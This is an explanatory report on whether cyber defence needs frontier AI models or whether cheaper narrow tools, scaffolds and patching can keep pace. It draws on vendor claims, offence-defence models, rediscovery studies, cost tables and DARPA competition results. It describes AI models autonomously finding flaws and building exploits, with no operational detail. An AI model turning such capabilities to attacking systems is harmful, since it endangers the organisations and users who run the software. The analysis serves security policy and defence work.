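# Do cyber defenders need frontier AI models, or can narrow tools keep pace with AI attackers?

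## The question, the terms and the two positions

AI systems can now find security flaws in software, and write working attacks on them, better than all but the most skilled people. Attackers and defenders can both use these systems, and people who work in computer security disagree about what defenders need in response. Some say defenders need the most capable general models, which would mean that a pause in AI development leaves them helpless. Others say cheaper models, older tools and quick patching are enough. They disagree partly because they use terms differently and partly because they have different stages of the same job in mind.

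### One flaw from start to finish

In March 2012 the developers of OpenSSL, a free library that websites use to encrypt their traffic, released a version with a bug that became famous as Heartbleed. The code did not properly check input from other computers, so a stranger could retrieve more of a server's memory than the server should have sent. That memory might hold passwords or encryption keys.

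Heartbleed was a vulnerability, or flaw, which is a mistake in software or its configuration that lets someone break its security. It was a memory-safety flaw, an error common in C and C++ in which a program reads or writes memory it should not. An exploit is a working attack that uses a vulnerability, in this case a program that collected the leaked memory. A researcher at Google and engineers at the security firm Codenomicon found the flaw in the spring of 2014, and on 7 April OpenSSL's developers published a patch, a corrected version of the code. Its CVE, the public identifier for a disclosed vulnerability, is CVE-2014-0160. For the two years before the patch, Heartbleed was a zero-day, a vulnerability with no fix available, and anyone who knew of it could have exploited it.

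The patch protected nobody until the people who ran each server installed it.

### The defender's chain of work

Every software flaw goes through much the same steps. Someone has to find it, validate it (show that it is real and could do harm), write a fix, ship the fix in a release and get the release installed on every machine that runs the software. Meanwhile, defenders also have to detect intrusions by anyone already exploiting the flaw.

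OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a sprint in which more than 250 people used the company's latest models to secure its own systems. Of the reported flaws, 37% were duplicates, and the company's AI agents could reproduce only 19.5% of findings in a running test system. OpenAI also had trouble installing fixes, despite having a large staff and some of the best models in the world. Follow-up checks found that some patches engineers had accepted into the code were not running on the company's machines.

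These steps probably don't all need the same tool. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort divides the work into scanning a large body of code, spotting flaws in a particular piece of it, sorting true reports from false ones, writing patches and constructing exploits. He argues that a model's rank on one of these tasks is a poor guide to its rank on another. Finding a subtle error in code that experts have read for decades may well take the strongest reasoning available, while installing a patch takes test machines, staff and permission to restart systems. Some steps are limited mainly by money. At the time of Heartbleed, OpenSSL received about $2,000 a year in donations.

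### Frontier models and narrow tools

A frontier general model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date, trained broadly rather than for security alone. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that the leading publicly available closed model on 3 December 2026 was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368 points on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's general index. An open-weight model is one whose parameters (the numbers it learned in training) anyone can download and run. The best of these, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337 points, which a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The lag looks longer in cyber work, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in October 2026. The laboratories may also have stronger models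 that they have not released.

"Narrow tool" here means any defensive tool short of a frontier general model. There are three tiers:

- Tools with no language model. Fuzzing, for example, runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see which make it fail. Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a stated specification.
- Small or specialised models. IBM's CyberPal 2.0 family, which the security company AISLE cites in *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity*, has between 4 and 20 billion parameters, few enough to run on a company's own machines. Cisco has released open-weight models called Antares that hunt for vulnerabilities in code, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports.
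- Systems built around a general model behind the frontier. The ordinary software around the model, its scaffold (many firms say "harness"), feeds it code, repeats runs and checks its answers. The security engineer Niels Provos used such a system with two commercially available Claude models to replicate findings from Mythos, a more capable model that Anthropic had restricted, according to Aspen Digital.

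The boundary of the last tier is unclear, because a system that competes with frontier models may itself include one. AISLE, for example, uses whichever model does best at a given task and has used Anthropic's models, among others.

The frontier also moves quickly. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* reported in October 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched or beat the company's frontier model from two months earlier at finding vulnerabilities in code, while being cheaper and faster. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year. Any third-tier system improves as the models behind the frontier improve, even if nobody changes its scaffold.

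This makes "defenders need a frontier model" ambiguous. It may mean that defence needs a level of skill that only the newest models have so far. Waiting would then solve the problem, since cheap models soon reach the same level. Or it may mean that defenders need to be ahead of attackers at every date, whatever the level, in which case waiting does not help because attackers get the cheap models too. In much of the public debate, people switch from one meaning to the other.

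### What would count as keeping pace

Defensive parity means that harm from exploited flaws does not rise as attackers' AI improves. Measuring it requires tracking the number of vulnerabilities with known attacks each quarter, the number of organisations hit and the amount of money lost. An open letter on OpenAI's page *A call for collective action on cyber defense* proposes similar measures, including how quickly defenders contain attacks and whether fixes work.

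Two handier measures can mislead. The number of new CVEs counts flaws that defenders find and fix as well as those that criminals use. *Beyond the Model* (2026), from the security firm CrowdStrike, notes that by late June 2026 the year's total had reached nearly two thirds of the figure for all of 2025. The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit can also mislead, because it falls when defenders disclose more flaws. If defenders disclose twice as many and attackers exploit as many as before, the share halves. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) studied the firms that got early access to a frontier model through Anthropic's Project Glasswing. It found that the share of flaws exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, while the number exploited did not change. The number matters for parity, and a steady number is good news only if attackers'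 AI improved over the same months. None of these counts includes attacks that nobody noticed.

Parity in this sense is different from defenders having equally good AI. A company could own the best model and still lose its data through an unpatched server. Another could use no AI and suffer no more than before because it took its old systems off the internet. According to a commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, if both sides can find vulnerabilities with comparable tools, the advantage shifts to other factors, such as niche skills or insiders.

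### The case for frontier models

Anthropic put the case for frontier models most forcefully in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported thousands of zero-days, flaws previously unknown to the software's developers, in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem. If these examples are typical, narrow tools miss serious flaws that only a better model can find.

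The rest of the argument is about timing. Attackers will get similar abilities within months, because open-weight models follow frontier models and nobody can switch them off. Defenders can use those months to fix old flaws, but only if they get the stronger model first. OpenAI calls this head start the defender's window, and lists frontier access and direct access to their own code as defenders' two structural advantages. *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) adds that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check software before its release. On this view, anything that slows frontier models but not the open-weight models behind them shortens the head start. IT Brief New Zealand quoted Elia Zaitsev, CrowdStrike's chief technology officer, as saying that attackers' interest in frontier models was "not a reason to slow down".

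The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government body that doesn't sell AI models, holds close to the same view. In its assessment of the cyber threat up to 2027, it judged that keeping pace with frontier AI capabilities will almost certainly be critical to cyber resilience in the coming decade. Defences can keep pace with those capabilities without using frontier models, although the judgement is often read as support for buying them.

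Even the AI laboratories argue less strongly than their headlines suggest that defenders need frontier models. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Brockman, writes that "what matters is less the specific tool" than getting capable AI to defenders now. Basic controls such as network isolation and safe patching are a large part of the company's own plan.

### The case for narrow tools

Fort, the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, holds that the advantage lies in the system around the model. Fort argues that a cheap model can read all of the code, while an expensive one has to be aimed at selected parts, and that broad coverage makes up for weaker reasoning. Fort concedes that Mythos is ahead of other models at constructing exploits, but argues that defenders seldom need complete exploits and constantly need reliable discovery, triage (sorting reported flaws into real and false,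 urgent and minor) and patching. *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* claims only that AISLE matches Mythos at discovering zero-days, not at writing exploits or at general reasoning.

A known weakness in the evidence for this position is that Fort gave small models the piece of code that contained the flaw, often with hints. Fort acknowledges that the results are therefore an upper bound on what the models would manage alone in a large codebase, but answers that a good scaffold narrows the search in the same way. One of the main disputes is whether cheap scaffolds do this reliably.

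CrowdStrike's experience supports the part about scaffolds. When the company used one class of frontier models with a generic workflow, close to 80% of the reported flaws were false. Its own scaffold reduced that to about 20%. The drop shows that a scaffold matters a great deal, but both figures come from frontier models, so they don't measure how much worse a cheaper model would do with the same scaffold.

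Others argue on practical grounds that companies can defend themselves without frontier models. Phil Venables, formerly head of security at Google Cloud, said in Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* that companies without access to Mythos could still find plenty of vulnerabilities by running an ordinary model on their code. Such a company is short of time to fix vulnerabilities, and a model that found more would only add to its backlog. Morgan Adamski of the consultancy PwC advised companies to concentrate on fundamentals such as access policies and vulnerability management. Axios reports that only about a quarter of attacks on companies with fewer than 1,000 employees involved exploiting a vulnerability. In its official guidance, NCSC New Zealand similarly recommends assuming that attackers will get in, watching for odd behaviour and putting fewer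 systems on the internet.

OpenAI's open letter takes a middle position, recommending capable, lower-cost models for broad coverage and frontier models for the hardest problems. Most of those quoted above could probably accept this, but they would still disagree about how many problems are hard and what happens to defenders who cannot get a frontier model.

### Who is selling what

Nearly everyone in this argument has something to sell. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) read and $125 per million written for Glasswing participants who had used up their free credits. Kimi K3.1 Pro cost $2 and $10 when it launched in October, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI has committed $1 billion to a programme that includes subsidised access to its cyber models (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*), which is generous and also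 builds a customer base.

AISLE sells a system that works with any model, and its article on specialised systems ends with an offer to audit the reader's code. CrowdStrike has ties to both sides. It joined Project Glasswing as a launch partner, and it sells the security platform whose expertise it says was decisive in its tests.

This doesn't make the claims false, but it is a reason to give extra weight to admissions against interest, such as Fort's about exploits and Brockman's about tools. Results that outsiders can check, such as a flaw confirmed by the software's maintainers, also deserve extra weight. Even these need careful interpretation. Axios reports that AISLE found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, while Mythos Preview found only one. The maintainers can confirm the flaws, but the comparison means little unless we know how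 long each system spent looking.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can show what the outcome depends on, such as whether the flaws in a program run out, but it cannot supply the numbers. Competitions measure whole automatic systems under equal rules and budgets, but the organisers planted most of the flaws, and there are no customers who delay installing patches. Controlled tests are the best way to compare a small model with a large one on the same task. They reveal less about the whole job, and Anthropic wrote in 2025 that real defensive work is more complicated than its evaluations can capture.

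The long records of fuzzing and formal verification show what tools without a language model achieve over many years, though they faced human attackers for most of that time. Field data come nearest to measuring parity, but they are limited by their comparison group. Mosk compared firms that had Mythos with Chinese and Russian technology firms that did not. That comparison can show what frontier access added, but not whether a cheaper model would have added as much with the same money and attention behind it. Case reports show that something can happen and how defenders coped, but not how often it happens, because victims and vendors choose which cases to publish.

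## Models and expert forecasts of whether AI favours attackers or defenders

Researchers debated whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security long before AI models could find flaws. They call this the offence-defence balance, a term from military studies for how much an attacker must spend to beat a defender who spends a given amount. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that people also use the term for the damage attacks do or how hard they are to carry out. Two people who disagree about the balance may therefore be measuring different things.

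### One flaw against all of them

The oldest argument for attackers is that they need only one flaw, while defenders have to close every one. That is true of a system with a single barrier, but most valuable systems have several. An attacker who breaks into a web browser usually still has to escape the compartment the browser runs in, take control of the machine and reach the server that holds the data, all without setting off an alarm. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on an Iranian nuclear facility, exploited four zero-days in Windows, according to Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*

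Suppose an attacker has a one in ten chance of getting past each of five independent layers of defence. The whole attack then works once in 100,000 tries. If better AI doubles the attacker's chance at every layer, the attack works 32 times as often, or about once in 3,100 tries. Two more layers would undo most of that increase. The more detailed model in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) behaves similarly. Its results depend heavily on how fast defenders detect an intruder compared with how fast the intruder gets through, but defenders who lose speed can compensate with a proportionate number of extra layers. They can also slow everyone down, for instance by requiring human approval for risky actions.

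This reply depends on the layers being independent, but one stolen administrator password may open several at once. Still, none of these measures requires a frontier model, although defenders need more of them when the attacker has one.

Attackers may not need a software vulnerability, so even a perfect tool for finding vulnerabilities would leave most of their routes open. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, cite Verizon's 2025 figures, in which attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 20% of breaches, by abusing credentials in 22% and by phishing in 16%. The security firm Mandiant, which investigates a different set of incidents, puts exploitation at 33%.

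### Owning the code

The main argument that AI favours defenders is that they own the code. Software makers have the full build system, the tests and the authority to ship a fix, and they can search a new version for vulnerabilities before attackers see it.

Makers have not always used this advantage well. In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) studied years of security reports for Firefox and for Chromium, the code behind Google's Chrome browser. Chromium's developers took an average of 12 days to patch flaws that affected only development versions, and 81 days to patch flaws in the stable versions most people use. Firefox's developers took 103 days for development versions and 74 for stable ones. Far more outside bug hunters reported flaws in stable versions of Chromium (1,297) than in development versions (198).

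The advantage also belongs to whoever writes the software. A hospital that buys its software can't usefully test it before release. With open-source software, attackers can read the development version too.

Whether a software maker needs a frontier model to secure its own code depends on what tools attackers have. If the maker searches a program before release and fixes the flaws its tool can find, little is left for an attacker with the same tool or a worse one, but an attacker with a better tool will still find flaws. The maker would then need to match the best model attackers can get, and to search its old code again each time that model improves.

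Attackers can use defenders' tools even when defenders own the code. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Potter, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists defensive abilities that help attackers just as much, such as finding flaws and working out their causes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that work on defensive AI may speed up attacks and unpredictably shift the balance between attackers and defenders.

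### When both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe asked what happens if attackers and defenders both get better at finding flaws. In their simplest model a program contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds and fixes D, also at random. The attacker is left with the flaws that the defender missed:

expected zero-days = A × (N − D) / N

Suppose an attacker and a defender put equal effort into searching a program with 100 flaws. If each finds 10, the attacker has 9 usable flaws that the defender missed. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25, which is the worst point for the defender. If each finds 90, the attacker has 9 again, and if both find all 100, the attacker has none. More searching therefore helps attackers at first and defenders later, because the two sides initially find mostly different flaws, but the defender eventually finds so many that hardly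 any remain for the attacker alone.

The model simplifies by assuming that nobody adds new flaws during the search and that a flaw stops being dangerous as soon as the defender finds it, even before it is patched. It also assumes that defenders spend the money. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) objects to this last assumption because some organisations patch slowly and invest little. For them, the turning point may never come.

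The theoretical model assumes that anyone who tries hard enough can find every flaw, and this assumption matters most to the dispute about frontier models. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, 20 of which only a frontier model can find. Defenders with cheaper tools find and fix the other 80. An attacker whose frontier model finds 50 of the original 100 at random will still have 10 usable flaws on average, and more searching with the cheap tools won't reduce that number. If cheap tools can find every flaw given enough runs, the theoretical model supports running them on a huge scale. If they can't, defenders need a frontier model to find the remaining flaws, or need to arrange their systems so that those flaws do little harm.

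*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) presents a newer model with a less hopeful long-run outlook for defenders. In this model, attackers gain partly by eroding the value of the defender's own AI, so their return grows with the amount of AI the defender has installed. A defender who starts with an advantage can therefore lose it by investing more in AI. The earlier model describes using AI to fix flaws, which stay fixed however clever the attacker becomes, while the newer one describes AI systems that watch for intruders, which an attacker can learn to fool.

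### Whether the flaws run out

The head start that advocates of frontier models want for defenders helps only if attackers and defenders tend to find the same flaws. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (2005), Rescorla asked whether looking for vulnerabilities was worthwhile and argued that attackers were unlikely to rediscover a flaw that a defender had found. The security researcher Bruce Schneier took the opposite view, that when one person finds a flaw, another soon will.

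The published estimates lie between these positions:

- Herr, Ablon and colleagues (2017), in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, presented the results of a study by the research organisation RAND of 207 zero-days that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. In a given year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.7% of them. The average flaw lasted 6.9 years.
- Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted duplicate reports to software makers and found a rate of 12.7% overall, from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in those two products came within a month.
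- Atefi and colleagues found that other people had rediscovered 8.6% of flaws in stable Chromium and 9.3% in stable Firefox.

Much of the spread comes from what each study counted. RAND compared a private stockpile with public disclosures, which is closer to the situation of attackers and defenders. RAND's rate also depends on the period. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* gives less than 1% for the first 90 days and 40% for the collection's whole life. The other two studies compared bug hunters with one another, who may be a poor stand-in for attackers. Atefi and colleagues found that attackers exploited noticeably different types of flaws from those hunters and in-house teams reported.

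Suppose attackers hold 50 flaws in a program, and defenders find and fix 100 at random. If the program has 2,000 flaws, the defenders have fixed 5% of them, so the overlap is about 5% and the attackers lose two or three flaws. If it has only 200, the overlap is about 50% and they lose 25. At the Android rate, the highest of those above, they would lose 11. An attacker with 50 flaws can carry on after any of these losses. An attacker with only two flaws has a one in four chance of losing both when the overlap is 50%, and a one in 400 chance when it is 5%.

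A low rediscovery rate could mean that flaws are plentiful or that they are few but hard to find. The difference hardly matters for the years RAND studied, because fixing a flaw did little to reduce attackers' supplies either way. It matters a lot once AI makes searching easy, because it determines whether strong models will exhaust the flaws or both sides will go on finding new ones for years.

Some evidence suggests that software flaws are plentiful, or at least that they have a very long tail. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) describes a rate of discovery that falls as a search goes on, at a speed that depends on who or what is searching. The exponent of this decline was between 2 and 4 for a simple kind of fuzzing and about 0.4 for a crowd of human bug hunters. When a search has run ten times as long, discoveries come at 1% of the earlier rate with an exponent of 2, but at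 40% with an exponent of 0.4. A fuzzer that has stopped finding flaws has probably found all it can, but the program may still have many left.

All these rates come from searches by people or by older tools. AI could raise the overlap by letting defenders search much more. Fixing 1,000 of the 2,000 flaws in the example would halve the attackers' supply, even though flaws are plentiful. AI could also change which flaws the two sides find. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that highly optimised tools may find the same flaws more often than people do, which would favour defenders. Potter and colleagues suggest the reverse, because AI output is partly random. The many duplicate reports in OpenAI's security sprint are some evidence that searches with similar models find the same flaws, though all of those searchers worked for one company.

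If similar models find similar flaws, the most useful model for a defender may be the one that attackers are using. A company worried about criminals with Kimi K3.1 Pro can run the same model on its own code, and needs a frontier model for this purpose only if it is worried about attackers who have one. Project Glasswing's results so far are consistent with little overlap between the flaws that defenders and attackers find. Mosk's count of exploited flaws held steady even as the firms disclosed many more flaws, although attackers may also have stepped up their efforts.

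### The cost of a real finding

The price of running a model is only part of the cost of finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues calculate the cost of the whole pipeline per real vulnerability. They include generating reports of possible flaws, checking them, establishing how much harm each real flaw could do, preparing fixes and tests, and the maintainers' work of reviewing and shipping the fixes. They argue that open-weight and frontier models should be compared on "total pipeline cost at a fixed quality target" rather than on the price of the model alone.

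A cheap model can be expensive to use because an expert has to check every report, including the false ones. The table uses invented figures. It assumes that checking one report costs $150 and leaves out the costs after checking, which would be about the same in each row. The filter in the last row is an automatic test that removes 95% of the false reports and keeps all the real ones, at negligible cost.

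| Pipeline | Cost of generating reports | Reports people check | Real flaws | Cost per real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model | $1,000 | 1,000 | 20 | $7,550 |
| Frontier model | $20,000 | 100 | 20 | $1,750 |
| Cheap model with filter | $1,000 | 69 | 20 | about $570 |

Without a filter, the model that costs a twentieth as much to run is more than four times as expensive per flaw. With these numbers, the cheap pipeline becomes cheaper per flaw than the frontier one once its filter removes about four fifths of the false reports. CrowdStrike's scaffold must have removed roughly 94% of false reports if it kept all the real ones, but it used frontier models, and a cheap model's mistakes could be harder to filter out.

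Real figures are incomplete, but they suggest that checking matters about as much as it does in the invented figures. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced 112 reports on Firefox, and Firefox's maker, Mozilla, accepted 22 as vulnerabilities. Nobody published the hours spent checking the reports, but Pesoli and colleagues estimate that checking all 112 would cost between $5,600 and $56,000, assuming half an hour to two hours per report at $100 to $250 an hour. For comparison, Anthropic spent less than $20,000 on a thousand runs of Mythos Preview, which produced several dozen findings. One of those runs, which cost under $50, found the old flaw in OpenBSD, but nobody could have known in advance which run would.

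The comparison works only if both pipelines can find the same flaws, because no filter can recover a flaw that the cheap model never recognises. A person who sends an open-source project a thousand unchecked reports saves money, but volunteers may then have to spend evenings and weekends checking them. Pesoli and colleagues therefore want whoever runs the search to check the reports and draft fixes before submitting them, and they recommend frontier models only where the extra reasoning justifies the price. Two of the three have ties to Bynario, which has its own interest in AI-assisted flaw-finding, though the cost calculation doesn't depend on whose product is used.

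### What experts expect

Most experts who have given an opinion expect attackers to gain first. Potter and colleagues surveyed people who work on AI and security by emailing colleagues and asking them to forward the survey. Of the 129 people who opened it, 34 finished. They expected the balance to favour attackers by 31.7% within two years, 12.8% within five and 0.46% within ten. These figures are more precise than a survey of 34 people recruited through the researchers' contacts can support, and the ten-year figure amounts to no advantage for either side.

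The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* surveyed 111 national security professionals, including officials, military officers and academics. Cybersecurity Dive reports that 57% of respondents thought AI was helping attackers more in the near term. More than eight in ten also thought it very likely that AI would improve every defensive task in the survey. The two findings are consistent because defenders can improve a great deal while attackers improve more.

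The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), written by a small group of academics and engineers to inform US decision-makers, best explains why attackers might gain first. AI can reduce the steps and time attackers need for work such as finding flaws, writing exploits and deceiving people. Defenders have to check alerts, coordinate teams and install patches without breaking anything, and these jobs are harder to speed up. Even with a frontier model, a hospital would still need permission to restart its machines. In the longer run, the National Academies think defenders could gain a lasting advantage, because they can see far more of their own systems than attackers can and could use AI to watch and repair them continuously.

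The UK's NCSC, in its judgement about keeping pace with frontier AI, described what defenders must cope with but didn't predict which side will win. Neither survey's question about the balance between attackers and defenders covered whether defenders could manage with weaker models. A respondent who expects attackers to gain because companies patch slowly has given no reason to buy a better model. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* also predicts an early opening for attackers, because defenders are slow and compliance-minded in adopting AI. Part of its case for optimism about defence is that security vendors can train dedicated models on data from their clients' networks. These models would count as narrow tools.

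Events in 2026 have tested some of the older forecasts. Garfinkel and Dafoe wrote in 2019 that people could still find flaws that automated tools could not. They thought defence would win decisively if tools ever found most of a system's flaws faster than programmers added new ones. The tools have improved greatly since, but they still seem far from meeting that condition. In April 2026 alone, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox, a browser that people and fuzzers had been searching for years.

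Potter and colleagues reviewed the literature up to August 2025 and found that AI could write simple exploits but could not chain several together. Within a year, Anthropic had demonstrated that Mythos Preview could develop exploits autonomously. The review also listed early access to advanced AI among the things that might help defenders in the long term, but Project Glasswing provided it by the following spring. Mosk found no evidence that attackers exploited the extra flaws that Glasswing firms disclosed. So the predicted early gain for attackers has not appeared at these large firms, although the two-year forecast runs into 2027 and smaller organisations may fare worse.

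*Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the think tank CNAS, lists the growing cost of running frontier models as one reason AI might help attackers more than defenders. For big software companies this worry now looks overstated, since Anthropic's search with Mythos Preview cost less than $20,000. But that is up to ten times OpenSSL's annual donations at the time of Heartbleed.

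## Competitions for automated flaw-finding, from 2016 to the DARPA AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US defence research agency, has run two contests that paid teams to build cyber reasoning systems, which find, prove and patch software flaws without human help. The first ended in 2016, before useful language models existed. The second ran from 2023 to 2025. Every finalist in it used language models, and the organisers recorded what each team spent.

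### The 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge

More than 100 teams entered the first contest, according to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, and seven reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Brumley (2018) describes the final as computer against computer, with an air gap to prevent human help. The machines had to find flaws in a set of programs, attack their rivals' copies and defend their own. They played 96 rounds in about nine hours, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge* archive.

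The organisers wrote the programs for the competition. These ran on a stripped-down operating system that accepted only seven kinds of request, according to slides from Tufts University. An ordinary operating system accepts hundreds.

Mayhem, built by ForAllSecure, a company with roots at Carnegie Mellon University, won the 2016 contest. It used symbolic execution, which treats a program's input as an unknown and works out which values would send the program down each path. Zurier (2016), in *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest*, reported that Mayhem won despite crashing more than halfway through. It scored 270,042 points to the runner-up's 262,036, according to Communications of the ACM, and less than 11% separated first place from last.

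The next day, the organisers of the annual hacking contest at DEF CON, a security conference, invited Mayhem to play against the best human teams and adopted the machines' format so that it could. Mayhem came last of 15. It scored 72,047 points, under 2% behind the team in 14th place but 37% behind the winners, according to the final scores from the organisers, Legitimate Business Syndicate (2016). It was ahead of some human teams at several points. So a system with no language model could nearly keep up with the weakest of the world's best teams, on small programs in a format designed for machines.

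### How the AI Cyber Challenge worked

For the second contest, which DARPA ran with the health research agency ARPA-H, the organisers planted flaws in real open-source software. Most of the planted flaws imitated ones that people had found before. The organisers wrote new flaws so that the language models couldn't have seen the answers in training.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account in *SoK*. They had access to the competition's database and the code of all seven finalists. Some of them built the winning system and others helped run the contest, so they know the details but aren't disinterested.

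A semifinal in August 2024 cut 42 teams to seven. In the final, the seven systems ran for about 143 hours without human intervention. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The scored round had 48 tasks, drawn from 24 open-source projects, with 63 planted flaws. In 16 tasks, the systems had 12 hours to find flaws anywhere in the program. In the other 32, they had six hours to decide whether a recent change to the code had introduced a flaw.

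A system could earn points on each task in four ways:

- Up to 2 points for a proof, an input that makes the program crash or misbehave.
- Up to 6 points for a patch that removed the flaw and kept the program working.
- Up to 1 point for judging whether a warning from a static analyser (a tool that looks for suspicious code without running it) was real.
- Up to 7 points for a bundle that correctly linked these items for one flaw, or a loss of up to 7 if any link was wrong.

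The score for a proof, patch or judgement fell steadily to half its initial value by the deadline. The organisers tested every patch against the proofs that all seven teams had submitted, so a patch that blocked only one route to a flaw scored nothing.

They also multiplied each task's score by a factor for accuracy. If r is the share of a system's submissions that were correct:

accuracy factor = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

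The penalty for incorrect submissions was light. A system that was right 90% of the time lost almost none of its score, and one that was right half the time lost 6%. A maintainer checking the second system's submissions by hand would spend far more than 6% of a working week on the incorrect half.

### What the systems found

The main figures come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) and, for the semifinal, from DARPA (2024). *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, by Carney, who managed the programme for DARPA, adds the number of flaws planted in the semifinal and the average patching times.

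| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

Other published percentages for the final include Axios's 77% found and 61% patched, which match DARPA's original count of 70 planted flaws. DARPA later corrected that count to 63, but the numbers of flaws found (54) and patched (43) stayed the same. DARPA's corrected page also says in one place that teams patched 68% of the vulnerabilities they identified, but 68% is the share of all planted flaws that they patched.

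The rise from 37% to 86% probably overstates how much the technology improved in a year. The final had much larger budgets and several practice rounds, and it dropped the semifinal's rule that a system got credit for a patch only if it had proved the flaw itself. Trail of Bits, a New York security firm that came second, rebuilt its system almost from scratch between the semifinal and the final, according to its *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk*.

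The organisers had neither planted nor known about the 18 real flaws. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, in 10 projects. In *Hack to the Future*, Woeste counts 27 issues that engineers could reproduce, but some were not security problems. Users of the document library Apache POI, for instance, are warned to expect errors of any type when it processes a file, so an input that merely causes an error doesn't count as a security problem. Of the 15 real Java flaws on Zhang and colleagues' list, 14 made the program run out of memory or stack space, which usually causes a crash rather than allowing a break-in. The systems could therefore find flaws that nobody had planted, but most of the ones they found were minor.

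### What it cost

The seven teams together spent $359,000 in the final, $82,000 of it on language models and the rest on computing. DARPA's best-known cost figure is $152 "per competition task". Carney's slides define this more exactly as the cost per success, counting any proof, patch, judgement or bundle as a success.

That is much less than the cost of finding a flaw. If DARPA divided total spending by the number of successes, it must have counted about 2,400 successes, though the systems found only 54 planted flaws and 18 real ones. The count probably includes many proofs of the same flaw. One system, Lacrosse, produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw before it ran out of resources and crashed.

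The table shows the cost more clearly. Its counts of correct proofs and patches, which exclude duplicates, are calculated from the submission counts and accuracy rates that Zhang and colleagues published.

| Team | Correct proofs | Correct patches | Spent on models | Spent on computing | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 | 31 | $29,400 | $73,900 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 28 | 19 | $21,100 | $18,500 | 219.4 |
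| Theori | 34 | 20 | $11,500 | $20,300 | 210.7 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 28 | 14 | $12,200 | $63,200 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 28 | 11 | $2,900 | $54,900 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 41 | 3 | $1,100 | $38,700 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1 | 1 | $600 | $7,100 | 9.6 |

Excluding Lacrosse, the teams spent about $900 to $2,700 for each flaw they proved, including patching. That is still cheap by the standards of security consulting, but these figures exclude the cost of building the systems. Trail of Bits (2025) reports that each finalist received $2 million for the final year of development.

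### Three designs

Before the results came out, Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* sorted the seven designs by how much they relied on language models. The top three teams each fell into a different group.

Team Atlanta, with members from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, combined every technique that seemed to help. Georgia Tech (2025) describes the team's system, Atlantis, as a fuzzer enhanced with several types of language model. Three flaw-finding modules ran side by side, so that if one failed on a program, another might still work. The language models analyzed the code and wrote small programs that generated promising inputs for the fuzzers. Eight different AI agents wrote patches. The team further trained a small open-weight Llama model to pick out the code these agents needed.

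Atlantis made most of its requests to three OpenAI models, o4-mini, GPT-4o and o3, but $20,000 of the $29,400 it spent went to Anthropic and $6,600 to OpenAI. The usual lists of each team's "top three models" rank models by number of requests, so they understate the role of more expensive models.

Atlantis also had a descendant of Mayhem's 2016 method, a mixture of symbolic execution and fuzzing. It contributed only 1.7% of the system's results.

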